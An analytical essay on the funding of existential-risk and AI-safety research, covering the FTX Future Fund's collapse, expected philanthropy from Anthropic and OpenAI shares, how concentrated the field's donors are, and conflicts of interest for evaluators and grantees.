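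Their warnings lost detail as they passed from person to person. One commenter had asked leading effective altruists in 2021 whether Bankman-Fried kept his agreements, and learned only that the early staff had left on bad terms and felt cheated. A commenter from Lightcone Infrastructure heard much more. Almost everyone this person asked thought Bankman-Fried lied more than most people, though none expected a huge fraud. They wanted to stay anonymous because they were afraid of him.

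Lightcone took the fund's money anyway. The commenter thought it was acceptable to take grants from an untrustworthy donor because this left more of the better donors' money for other projects. That reasoning has some merit if the only risk is that the donor stops paying. It is much weaker if creditors can demand the money back, because the recipient may then need the better donors to cover the debt. The commenter was more cautious about long-term ties and had encouraged Lightcone to borrow from someone else when it bought a property.

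Two organisations turned down money from the fund. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, declined $7.5 million after making its usual checks, and the research organisation MITRE declined $485,000. Neither would explain why, so their decisions do not show that an ordinary charity could have detected the fraud. Ridge Barker, a lawyer who spoke to Bloomberg News, thought it unreasonable to expect charities to detect it when investors such as Sequoia Capital had examined FTX with far greater resources and still put money in.

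That defence is convincing for most grantees, who had never met Bankman-Fried. It is weaker for the fund's leaders, because they belonged to the same small movement as the people who had left Alameda. MacAskill was personally close to Bankman-Fried, according to Fortune (2022), and rejected suggestions that effective altruism shared the blame for his actions.

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charities had known about the fraud. That finding covers two of the central figures, Beckstead and MacAskill, who had both been trustees of Effective Ventures. But Effective Ventures published only the conclusion, saying that more detail would betray confidences and give up legal protections. It also acknowledged that knowledge of a crime "isn't the only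 concern".

The Charity Commission, the British regulator, had a narrower purpose. It was worried that two trustees of the British charity also had roles at FTX's foundation. It found no evidence of improper conduct by them, according to Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024). It was also satisfied that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's assets after the collapse. It did not set out to judge whether they should have trusted Bankman-Fried.

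The evidence that the leaders didn't know about the fraud is therefore stronger than the evidence that they didn't ignore doubts about Bankman-Fried's honesty. People still dispute who heard the warnings from Alameda and in how much detail, and Mintz's unpublished findings might settle some of this.

Ordinary administrative checks might have reduced the damage even if they had not exposed the fraud. Soon after the launch, a University of California, Irvine administrator wrote publicly that the university could not confirm the FTX Foundation's charitable status. Someone at Berkeley asked for its full name and address. 1Day Sooner's first grant came from North Dimension, one of the FTX companies that later went bankrupt. A recipient who asked why that company was paying might have learned that the money was not coming from a foundation with its own assets.

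The fund could also have promised only money it already held. It never disclosed an endowment, and its grantees planned their lives around a fortune that depended on one young company in a volatile industry. Money set aside would have kept the grants going if FTX had merely shrunk or Bankman-Fried had lost interest. It would not have protected grantees from the fraud, because the FTX estate could have claimed an endowment just as it claimed the grants.

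## Fortunes from AI company shares

Four years after FTX failed, existential-risk charities' hopes for large donations again depend mostly on the value of a few young companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its founders and many of its employees have promised to give away much of their stock, and a nonprofit owns about a quarter of its rival OpenAI. Very little of this wealth has reached charities so far, and hardly any is earmarked for existential-risk work.

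Charities in this field expect more from Anthropic than from other technology companies because of the people who work there. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jack Clark, another founder, have signed a public pledge to give at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

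### What Anthropic and its staff have promised

Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the value of that pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer put it at $37.8 billion. The pledge roughly tripled in value within nine months without the founders promising a larger share, and its value could fall just as easily.

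Founders often keep their shares because selling them would mean losing control of the company, but Anthropic's founders have less reason to do so. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held by a company the founders own, that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters but no claim on profits. The founders could give away all their ordinary stock and keep those votes. A separate trust can elect a majority of the board.

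The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) made the plan subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, growth to $2.25 trillion could take the fund's stake to 7 per cent, or $157.5 billion, more than double its value at the listing price.

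The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Unlike a private foundation, it will not have to pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns. Anthropic has said it will report on the fund's activities, but Sarah Wolfolds, a Cornell scholar of nonprofits, said in AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) that "transparency is voluntary" and that decisions stay with the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that, a week after the announcement, Anthropic had not settled who would receive the money or how it would govern the fund. The only use it discussed at length was helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic intends to keep its own safety research inside the company.

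Employees can give shares too, and Anthropic matches their gifts. The match for early hires was three to one, so one who donated $1 million of stock directed $4 million to charity. About half the staff take part in matching, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). The company pays its match in Class N stock, which has the same economic value as ordinary shares but no vote, so a charity that holds it benefits financially if Anthropic does well.

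Anthropic says that the fund, the founders' pledge and the matched gifts will together put roughly a fifth of its shares toward public purposes. The founders' pledge is about 7.5 per cent of the company and the fund is 5 per cent, which leaves about 7.5 per cent for employees' gifts and the match.

| Source | Approximate value ($ billion) | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 112 | A promise to give |
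| Employees' gifts and company match | 113 | Mostly shares that staff could not yet sell or give |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 75 | A plan, with no recipients named |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | 130 | Shares the foundation owns |

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation already owns 26 per cent of OpenAI. The $130 billion valuation of that stake may be out of date, since AFP dates it to the company's restructuring in 2025. Even at that figure, the stake is worth more than the Gates Foundation's endowment.

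In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that it would distribute $1 billion over the next year. The money was to go to health and life sciences, "AI resilience", workers who lose their jobs to AI, and children's mental health, according to Klein (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants*. An OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, leads the resilience programme, and Jacob Trefethen came from Coefficient Giving to run the health grants. AI resilience is the area closest to existential risk, but it can also include much work unrelated to extinction. The foundation later committed $60 million over three years to AI weather and crop forecasting for small farmers, according to *Live models and dashboards of anticipated AI wealth* (2026).

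The $1 billion is less than 1 per cent of the foundation's stake. The usual 5 per cent payout would be $6.5 billion a year. As of late September, the foundation had not yet paid most of what it had promised.

The foundation also appoints OpenAI's board and holds most of its own wealth in OpenAI shares. A researcher who takes its money to study the dangers of OpenAI's models therefore depends on the body responsible for the company.

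### From a pledge to a grant

An Anthropic employee who wants to fund a safety institute may not be able to do so for a long time. A pledge to donate may also have no legal force. The 10 per cent pledge that Amodei and Clark signed, for example, is not binding.

Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, written before the listing, expected a 180-day lockup for the average employee, which would end on 18 May. It predicted that money would reach donor-advised funds in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest. The money would then still have to be passed on to charities, and American law sets no deadline for that. An institute that hires staff because of the listing may have to pay them for a year or more before it receives any of this money.

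Few of the early gifts went to existential-risk work. The largest publicly known gift from AI workers as a group was $40 million for farm animals, made after a popular podcast took up the subject (Fore, 2026, *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*). At least one Anthropic founder planned to give to a government savings scheme for American children. The company itself has given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs political candidates who support AI safety regulation.

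Large gifts to safety research could still come later. Coefficient Giving is expanding partly because it expects them, but the expectations of likely recipients are weak evidence of what donors will do.

### Forecasts of $40 billion a year

In the most widely quoted forecast, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving later gave a figure of roughly $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, assuming that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares. TNW notes that Berger presented this as a projection from a model.

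Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* reaches a figure of this size from the $400 billion that OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's donors might hold between them, 10 per cent of which is $40 billion. Both numbers are very uncertain. The sums in the table above total about $430 billion, and the next table varies the share price and the rate of spending.

| Charitable assets | Spending 5% a year | Spending 10% a year |
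|---|---|---|
| Share prices halve: $215 billion | $11 billion | $22 billion |
| Late 2026 values: $430 billion | $22 billion | $43 billion |
| Share prices double: $860 billion | $43 billion | $86 billion |

*Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for Global Development, estimates philanthropic spending of $50–100 billion a year over the next few years. At a 10 per cent spending rate, that would require $500 billion to $1 trillion in assets.

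Ten per cent is nearly twice the median payout of American private foundations. The historian Benjamin Soskis thinks AI donors may give faster than earlier ones because they see both "extreme peril" and great promise in the technology, but he notes that few technology executives have ever given away their entire fortunes. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend to give modestly at first because they are busy, but he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually. Spending tens of billions well also requires staff and organisations that do not exist yet.

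These forecasts cover giving to every cause, from malaria to farm animals. No donor has promised a set share to existential risk, but 5% of $40 billion a year would be $2 billion, about twice what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

Thousands of employees with money to give could make the field much less dependent on one couple. But *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a forum post based on conversations with Anthropic staff, reports that most would rather find a fund manager they trust than evaluate charities themselves. If they choose the same few managers, the number of people deciding where the money goes will grow much less than the number of donors.

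### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

Dustin Moskovitz, the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, was one of Anthropic's first investors and had a non-voting seat at its board meetings. Some of the groups he funds assess AI companies, so he could gain or lose from what his grantees conclude.

*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times report on the investment. In early 2025, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved the investment into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit, and the newspaper gave the stake's value only as "billions of dollars".

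In a post calling for a congressional investigation, Bass (2026) says the shares went to the Good Ventures Foundation and make up most of its portfolio. He puts their value at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Bass is a hostile critic, and the couple have not confirmed his figures.

Bass writes that METR, which Amodei has proposed as an outside evaluator of Anthropic's models, is "on Anthropic's payroll." He argues that METR and the groups around it rely on funders whose budgets rise and fall with Anthropic's share price, so none of them can risk damaging the company. He adds that the same funders pay for journalism about AI's dangers, which he thinks creates demand for the evaluators.

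That last sentence is wrong if taken literally. METR told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. This reply does not refute Bass's broader argument, because METR's rule does not cover a foundation that only owns shares in an AI company. How much the argument matters for METR depends on how much of METR's income comes from such a foundation, directly or through other grantees.

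Other groups have looser rules. Epoch AI takes money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy in March 2026 on gifts from those companies' employees. Transformer, which has reported on this conflict, is also subject to it, since it discloses that it relies mainly on Coefficient Giving for its funding.

Bass thinks the money makes grantees exaggerate the danger, but some critics who want AI development to stop think it makes funders too gentle with Anthropic. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Karnofsky has argued for safety measures that companies can adopt without slowing down, and has noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review it. Anthropic's safety policy requires its outside reviewers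 to have no financial interest in the company.

Moskovitz responds that he and Tuna "invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing", and he now says that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. His gift to MIRI is some evidence for his account, because MIRI campaigns against the kind of AI that Anthropic is trying to build, and a donor who only wanted to protect the share price would be unlikely to fund that. But one grant cannot show how he or his advisers treat less prominent critics.

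Moving the shares to a nonprofit addresses personal profit, but if the nonprofit funds AI safety work, its grantees will still have more money when Anthropic does well. The resulting bias could favour Anthropic over other AI companies. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds heavily, helped investigate OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and a finding that hurt OpenAI might have helped Anthropic, its main rival. There is no sign that this affected the investigation, but it is harder for Redwood to prove its independence than it would be if its largest funder had no link to Anthropic.

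### If the shares fall

Suppose a funder has $10 billion, half of it in one AI company and half in investments that hold their value. If the company's shares fall by 60 per cent, the funder's stake drops from $5 billion to $2 billion, leaving it with $7 billion in total, a loss of 30 per cent. If it spends a tenth of its assets each year, its grants fall from $1 billion to $700 million.

The other half would probably fall too, since a crash in one large AI company would pull down other technology shares. A 20 per cent drop in that half would cost another $1 billion and bring the total loss to 40 per cent. Employees who hold the same stock would be poorer at the same time, so grantees could not turn to them to fill the gap.

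The effect of a fall in AI share prices on existential-risk research would depend heavily on its cause. If the shares fell after a serious accident, or during a price war that tempted companies to skip safety tests, funding for outside scrutiny would run short when it was most valuable. If they fell because AI had stopped improving, there would be less danger to study, and the smaller budget might do little harm.

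The same reasoning supports keeping the shares. Fast progress in AI would probably raise both the danger and the share price, so a funder that held AI stock would have the most to spend when the risk was growing fastest. This argument holds during a long boom but not if there is a sudden crash.

A funder worried about a crash could sell its shares in stages and set aside cash for the grants it has already promised. Selling would also reduce the conflict of interest, but it can be expensive. By Bass's figures, selling the whole Moskovitz stake in early 2025 would have raised $500 million and given up more than $7 billion.

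## How concentrated the funding is

In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed roughly 70 to 85 per cent of the private money that outsiders can trace to AI safety and biosecurity. The effective number of funders was below two by most calculations. Nuclear funding was much less concentrated, even when the MacArthur Foundation was its biggest donor.

### The funders side by side

The sums in the table are not adjusted for inflation. The figure for the Global Challenges Foundation is based on an assumed annual payout of 5 per cent of its founding gift.

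| Funder | Source of the wealth | Years active | Yearly sums | Who decides | How it ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | Cars | From the early 1960s | $4.5 million set aside in 1973 | President and board | Moved to other causes after the Cold War |
| Carnegie Corporation | Steel | Since 1983 | About $4 million on average | Staff and board | Largest nuclear funder |
| MacArthur Foundation | Insurance and property | 1984–2023 | About $15 million in 2014–2020 | Staff and board | Chose to leave |
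| Peter Thiel | PayPal and venture capital | 2005–2015 | About $160,000 on average | Thiel | Stopped giving |
| Ted Turner, through NTI | Media shares | From 2001 | $50 million promised | NTI's staff and board | Shares collapsed; NTI found other donors |
| Skoll Global Threats Fund | eBay | 2009–2017 | About $12 million | Fund's staff | Spent its money and closed |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Share trading | Since 2012 | Perhaps $2–4 million | Staff and board | Outlived its founder |
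| Coefficient Giving | Facebook and later investments | Since 2015 | $198 million in 2024, $416 million in 2025 | Staff, then Moskovitz and Tuna | Growing fast |
| Longview Philanthropy | Many wealthy donors | Since 2018 | $50–60 million in 2025 | Staff and the donors | Growing fast |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Skype and cryptocurrency | Since 2019 | $2–42 million | Part-time evaluators, then Tallinn | Active |
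| Future of Life Institute | Buterin's tokens | Since 2021 on this scale | $7–27 million in grants, 2023–2025 | Institute's leaders | Living off the gift |
| FTX Future Fund | Cryptocurrency exchange | February–November 2022 | $132 million in four months | Staff and regrantors | Bankrupt |
| OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors | AI company shares | Just starting | Mostly promises | Foundation's leaders; individual donors | Little paid so far |

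The newer fortunes are on a different scale. Coefficient committed more in 2025 than MacArthur would have given nuclear groups in 27 years.

### The calculation for 2025

Coefficient committed $351 million to AI safety and $65 million to biosecurity in 2025, a total of $416 million. Longview Philanthropy directed over $50 million to more than 50 projects, mostly through private funds and advice to rich donors. Its public fund raised only $1.5 million from 2,171 people, about $690 each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended about $35 million. Among these three funders, Coefficient accounts for 83 per cent of the total, and the effective number of funders is 1.4.

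Smaller funders change the result less than their number suggests, and their figures are rough:

- The Future of Life Institute made grants of about $27 million, some of them for other subjects.
- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave about $10 million for AI safety research.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has raised $30 million in three years, according to Manifund, but has not reported what it spent. An even rate would be $10 million a year.
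- The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and new projects, has historically given about $6 million a year. It has published no grant updates since early 2024, so this may be too high.
- Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports just over $1 million in six months. Doubling that gives a stand-in of $2 million for 2025.

Another funder, the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures, planned to give about $30 million in 2025, though part of that goes to animal welfare and other causes.

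| Count for 2025 | Total ($ million) | Top-funder share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, Longview and SFF | 501 | 83% | 1.4 |
| Add the five smaller funders | 556 | 75% | 1.7 |
| Add Macroscopic as well | 586 | 71% | 1.9 |
| Same, but put Coefficient at $500 million | 670 | 75% | 1.8 |
| Same as the third row, but credit a fifth of Coefficient's money to 20 outside donors | 586 | 57% | 2.9 |

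Double counting between these funders seems to have little effect. Coefficient has supported the Long-Term Future Fund, but removing that fund raises the top share by less than one percentage point. The count omits Manifund's own grants because other funders give through its platform. It includes the Future of Life Institute's grants but not the Lightcone Foundation's transfers to the institute, because including both would count the same money twice.

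Coefficient Giving's outside donors could matter much more. They supplied about a fifth of the money it directed across all causes in 2025. The last row applies the same share to AI and biosecurity, which probably overstates their contribution there because most of the outside money went to global health.

Coefficient's figure is for commitments, some of which cover several years. If only $300 million of that fell due in 2025, Coefficient's share in the third row would drop to 64 per cent.

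Some private gifts are certainly missing from the third row. But Coefficient's share would fall to half only if the missing gifts from other funders totaled $246 million, considerably more than the $170 million the row includes from all of them combined.

### A much lower estimate

One of Coefficient Giving's statements suggests the field is far less concentrated. It compared AI safety funding with climate philanthropy of $9–15 billion, which it said was about 20 times as large. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024. Coefficient's stated commitments to AI that year were $168 million, or 22 to 37 per cent of the implied total.

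The ratio compares climate giving in 2023 with AI giving in 2024, but the difference in years does not explain the gap. Climate giving rose to $11.7–18.4 billion in 2024, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026), so using 2024 figures for both would raise the ratio to about 25.

Rounding could explain some of the gap. If "about 20" was a rounding of 25 and climate philanthropy was at the bottom of its range, AI safety would have received $360 million and Coefficient's share would have been 47 per cent.

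The two figures may also cover different work. Coefficient Giving describes the $168 million as money for technical safety, security and field-building, which may exclude its AI policy grants. A survey for the following year, *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026), supports this suspicion. Moore estimated that about half of Coefficient's money went to global catastrophic risks. Half of $1 billion is $500 million, which is $84 million more than the total of its published AI and biosecurity figures.

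The estimate of all AI safety philanthropy may include donors whom public tallies miss, such as those who take Coefficient's advice but pay grantees directly. Coefficient may also have used a broad definition of AI security. Without its list of donors, outsiders can't tell how much each factor adds to the estimate.

*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, by an evaluator from SFF's 2024 round, puts Good Ventures' share of philanthropic AI safety funding at over 50 per cent, which is between the two extremes, and its share of many individual grantees' funding at 80 per cent. This fits the climate comparison if the whole field received $450 million and Good Ventures gave at least $225 million, about $57 million more than the published $168 million. Somewhat over half is therefore a reasonable estimate for AI in 2024. A share as low as 22 per cent is hard to believe, since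 Coefficient wrote that it and Good Ventures were a "concentrated share" of the field.

### Earlier years and 2026

The oldest survey, AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, counts spending by recipients, so it cannot show how many donors there were. It estimates that the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent $1.75 million between them in 2014, when they did almost all the work in the field. Spending rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes. Musk's $10 million gift in 2015 was about three times the whole field's spending that year.

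Among the main funders of AI safety and biosecurity in 2024, Coefficient committed $198 million. Longview gave at most about $30 million, based on Manifund's later count, in which its 2025 total of over $60 million was more than double the year before. Adding Macroscopic, SFF, the Future of Life Institute, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund brings the total to about $305 million. Coefficient's share was 65 per cent, and the effective number of funders was 2.2. In 2025, the figures for the same seven funders were 71 per cent and 1.9.

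Giving What We Can surveys organisations connected to effective altruism. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)* (Moore and Hoeijmakers, 2025) estimated that these organisations moved $1.2 billion in 2024, a fifth of it to catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy moved about $650 million, also a fifth of it to catastrophic risks, which was 54 per cent of the catastrophic-risk money. Another fifth of Open Philanthropy's money went to "meta charities", a category that probably includes some training and field-building for AI safety. Counting all of that category as catastrophic-risk funding raises Open Philanthropy's share to 72 per cent.

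The next survey had no separate category for meta charities. Moore estimated that catastrophic risks received 30 per cent of all the money in 2025, made up of half of Coefficient's money and a tenth of everyone else's. If Coefficient moved a fraction *c* of the total, then 0.5*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*) = 0.3, so *c* is 0.5. Half of Coefficient's share is 0.25 of the total, so Coefficient supplied 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or 83 per cent, of the catastrophic-risk money. The percentages are heavily rounded, and Moore had no good figures for Macroscopic or the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Still, the survey and the direct count both suggest that concentration rose between 2024 and 2025.

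Coefficient's share of the funding is probably falling in 2026, even though it has more than doubled its giving. Longview's cumulative total for AI rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, a pace of about $354 million a year. Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million, and SFF expected to give $20–40 million. On these figures, Coefficient's giving of at least $1.15 billion is 70 per cent of the four funders' total, down from 77 per cent in 2025. Counting the $130 million in grants that the OpenAI Foundation had announced by the summer would lower the share to 65 per cent, although some of those grants may be for other causes.

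Most of this growth comes from established funders. Manifund found that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

### Nuclear, biological and AI risks

| Risk and period | Total ($ million) | Largest funder's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 2025 | 515 | Coefficient, 68% | 2.1 |
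| Biological, 2025, specialist funders only | 73 | Coefficient, 90% | 1.2 |
| Biological, with Gates and Wellcome's vaccine money | 113 | Coefficient, 58% | 2.5 |
| Nuclear, yearly average for 2014–2020 | 47 | MacArthur, 32% | 3.3 to 9.8 |

The AI row includes all of Longview's $50 million, although some of it went to nuclear work. The narrow count for biology includes $65 million from Coefficient, $2.6 million from SFF and about $5 million from Sentinel Bio, a specialist grantmaker. The wider count adds the $20 million a year that the Gates Foundation and Wellcome each originally promised to CEPI. Biosecurity is the most concentrated of the three fields by the narrow count, but less concentrated than AI if ordinary vaccine development is included.

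Toma gives the nuclear total and MacArthur's contribution but not every other donor's, so we can only estimate a range for the effective number of donors. The upper end is about 9.8 (1 ÷ 0.32²), which assumes all the other donors were so small that only MacArthur's share matters. The lower end is 3.3, which assumes two others each gave as much as MacArthur and a fourth gave the remaining $2 million. Even at 3.3, nuclear funding would be far less concentrated than AI funding in 2025.

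The yearly totals varied widely. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* (2022), lists $83.7 million for 2018 and $33.5 million for 2020, from the same funders' database that Toma used. MacArthur's average of $15 million would be 18 per cent of the 2018 total and 45 per cent of the 2020 total. MacArthur itself claimed a 45 per cent share, but the match may be a coincidence.

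Nuclear funding has since shrunk and may depend heavily on the Carnegie Corporation of New York. In its *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025), Carnegie promised up to $4 million of the consortium's $10.2 million, or 39 per cent, but it supplied 55 per cent of the first round. Carnegie announced $8.2 million in January 2026. If that was a full year's giving, it was about 27 per cent of the $30 million a year that Todd thought the field had left.

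Work on other dangers, or on catastrophic risks in general, receives so little money that one grant could completely change the figures. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* attributes about $161,000 of SFF's money, less than 0.5 per cent, to this work. A reader of Jacco's tally observed that several of the best-known general institutes, including Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had shrunk.

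### Donors, decision-makers and assets

At most of these funders, the donor does not pick the grants. Moskovitz and Tuna supplied between 57 and 71 per cent of the $586 million in the fullest count for 2025, while Coefficient's staff directed 71 per cent. Manifund estimates that about 70 of those staff work on AI safety, including a share of the support staff. Since approvals became faster in 2026, many of them choose grants individually, but they still share leaders, a budget and a strategy.

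At other funders, small groups decide on grants. Longview had six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear weapons at the start of 2026. Its private *Frontier AI Fund* raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations. The Long-Term Future Fund's part-time staff are equivalent to about one full-time person. Donors who follow Coefficient's own recommendations add to its influence, but Coefficient also refers donors to Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which choose grants independently of it, so donations made there add to their influence instead.

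The donors' wealth comes from a narrower range of sources than the list of donors suggests. Coefficient, SFF, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences, which draw mainly on technology or cryptocurrency fortunes, account for 83 per cent of the $586 million. The older nuclear foundations' endowments came from steel, insurance and cars, so a fall in one industry's shares was unlikely to hurt all of them equally.

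Gifts from AI company employees could make the field more diverse by one of these measures and less diverse by another. Suppose Good Ventures gives $1 billion a year and 1,000 Anthropic employees give $1 million each. The effective number of donors is 4.0. If two fund managers each direct half of the employees' money, the effective number of decision-makers is 2.7. If the employees' money all comes from Anthropic shares, and Good Ventures' money comes half from Anthropic shares and half from one other company, the effective number of assets is 1.6.

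## What dependence on a few funders has done

When one couple supplies well over half of a field's money, their opinions affect nearly everyone in it. Critics say that relying on so few donors has steered research, made some good work hard to fund, discouraged criticism and left institutes vulnerable when a donor leaves. Defenders reply that the same donors paid for the field when almost nobody else would. Much of the evidence comes from people who were distributing, receiving or seeking the money.

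### Did the donors set the agenda?

Campos and Schiff make the fullest academic case that a few funders shaped existential-risk research, at least on AI. By their count, Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million for work on extreme risks from AI by 2023, which let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through training, conferences and new organisations. Before 2015, much of the field followed MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which thought that AI might improve very suddenly and would be extremely hard to make safe. Holden Karnofsky and the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano expected more gradual progress. They favoured experiments on existing systems and close work with AI companies, and their approach gained ground as Open Philanthropy's grants grew.

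One of those grants gave $30 million to OpenAI. Critics think it helped the company succeed and so sped up the development of dangerous AI. Defenders, including Dustin Moskovitz, say that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given the funder some influence over the company's approach to safety.

The larger claim about the agenda has the same difficulty. Campos and Schiff wrote a history and did not test cause and effect, and researchers had their own reasons to move in the same direction as the money. AI systems became good enough to be worth experimenting on. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, much of the field turned to policy and Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its policy grants, but policymakers were also suddenly looking for experts.

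Campos and Schiff also suspect that friendships between funders and people at AI companies make it harder to fund anything very hostile to those companies. Animal welfare campaigners have won concessions by combining private negotiation with the threat of public embarrassment, and AI safety has no movement of comparable size. Donors' reluctance could be one reason, but the field also began among technical researchers, when the public took little interest in AI risk.

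Donors have visibly affected how much work gets done, as Open Philanthropy's slow start in technical safety showed. Their influence on ideas is harder to trace, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about the dangers of AI before their main donors began funding them.

A better test would be a case where a donor stopped funding research for reasons unrelated to its quality. Good Ventures did this in 2024, but nobody appears to have counted how many researchers left the affected fields.

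### What Good Ventures would not fund

That year Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" and by default would not enter new causes in the near term. The cuts were less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one area. Good Ventures made the decision itself rather than leaving it to Open Philanthropy's staff. It said that working on so many subjects had taken too much of its leaders' time and energy, that the cuts did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

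Good Ventures did not list the areas it was dropping. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *An update from Good Ventures*, readers named work on wild animals, invertebrates and "digital minds" (whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally). Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure added the rationality community, the people around the LessWrong forum.

Moskovitz answered critics at length in the discussion. He had found that attention, energy and political influence run out sooner than money. He also felt responsible for whatever he funded, and was tired of discovering that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed. He worried that research on digital minds would make people think AI is dangerous only if it becomes conscious. He objected that readers who summed this up as a fear of bad publicity had missed most of his reasons.

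Habryka argued that unusual subjects had attracted other donors, including Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, so dropping these subjects would shrink the field's support. Moskovitz thought the subjects were putting other donors off. Both relied on anecdotal evidence. But Berger accepted that his staff at Open Philanthropy would lose a "non-trivial" share of their most valuable grants. This is the clearest evidence that one donor's limits can stop work that experts want to fund, since both the donor and the adviser said so.

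Lightcone, for example, lost support in stages. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes a $2.96 million award that included a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's work outside LessWrong and some new projects. Good Ventures then stopped accepting any recommendation to fund the organisation. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. He was appealing for donations at the time, but at least one Open Philanthropy grantmaker, Eli Rose, has publicly praised the forum's record.

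Lightcone's budget fell from $8 million a year to $3 million, partly because it also lost its FTX funding. Habryka expected Lightcone to close if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. By June, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised towards a $2 million goal, though gifts made elsewhere may have brought the total higher.

Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that some conservative groups might do useful work on AI policy but not be a good fit for Good Ventures. Even if the field's biggest funder is willing to give, its grant could weaken some political groups in the debates they hope to influence, because right-of-centre groups gain credibility from right-of-centre funders and groups working on European policy gain it from European ones.

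Some of these limits have since been relaxed. The day before Coefficient published that remark, Berger announced that Good Ventures was open to funding work on digital minds again. It would also consider more right-of-centre AI policy work and some research on the long-run future, case by case. In early 2026 Moskovitz gave $10 million to MIRI, which did more than any other organisation to create the rationality community, so he had no blanket rule against funding people connected with it. The gift doesn't show that researchers who lost support in 2024 got it back. Each change also still depended on the same couple.

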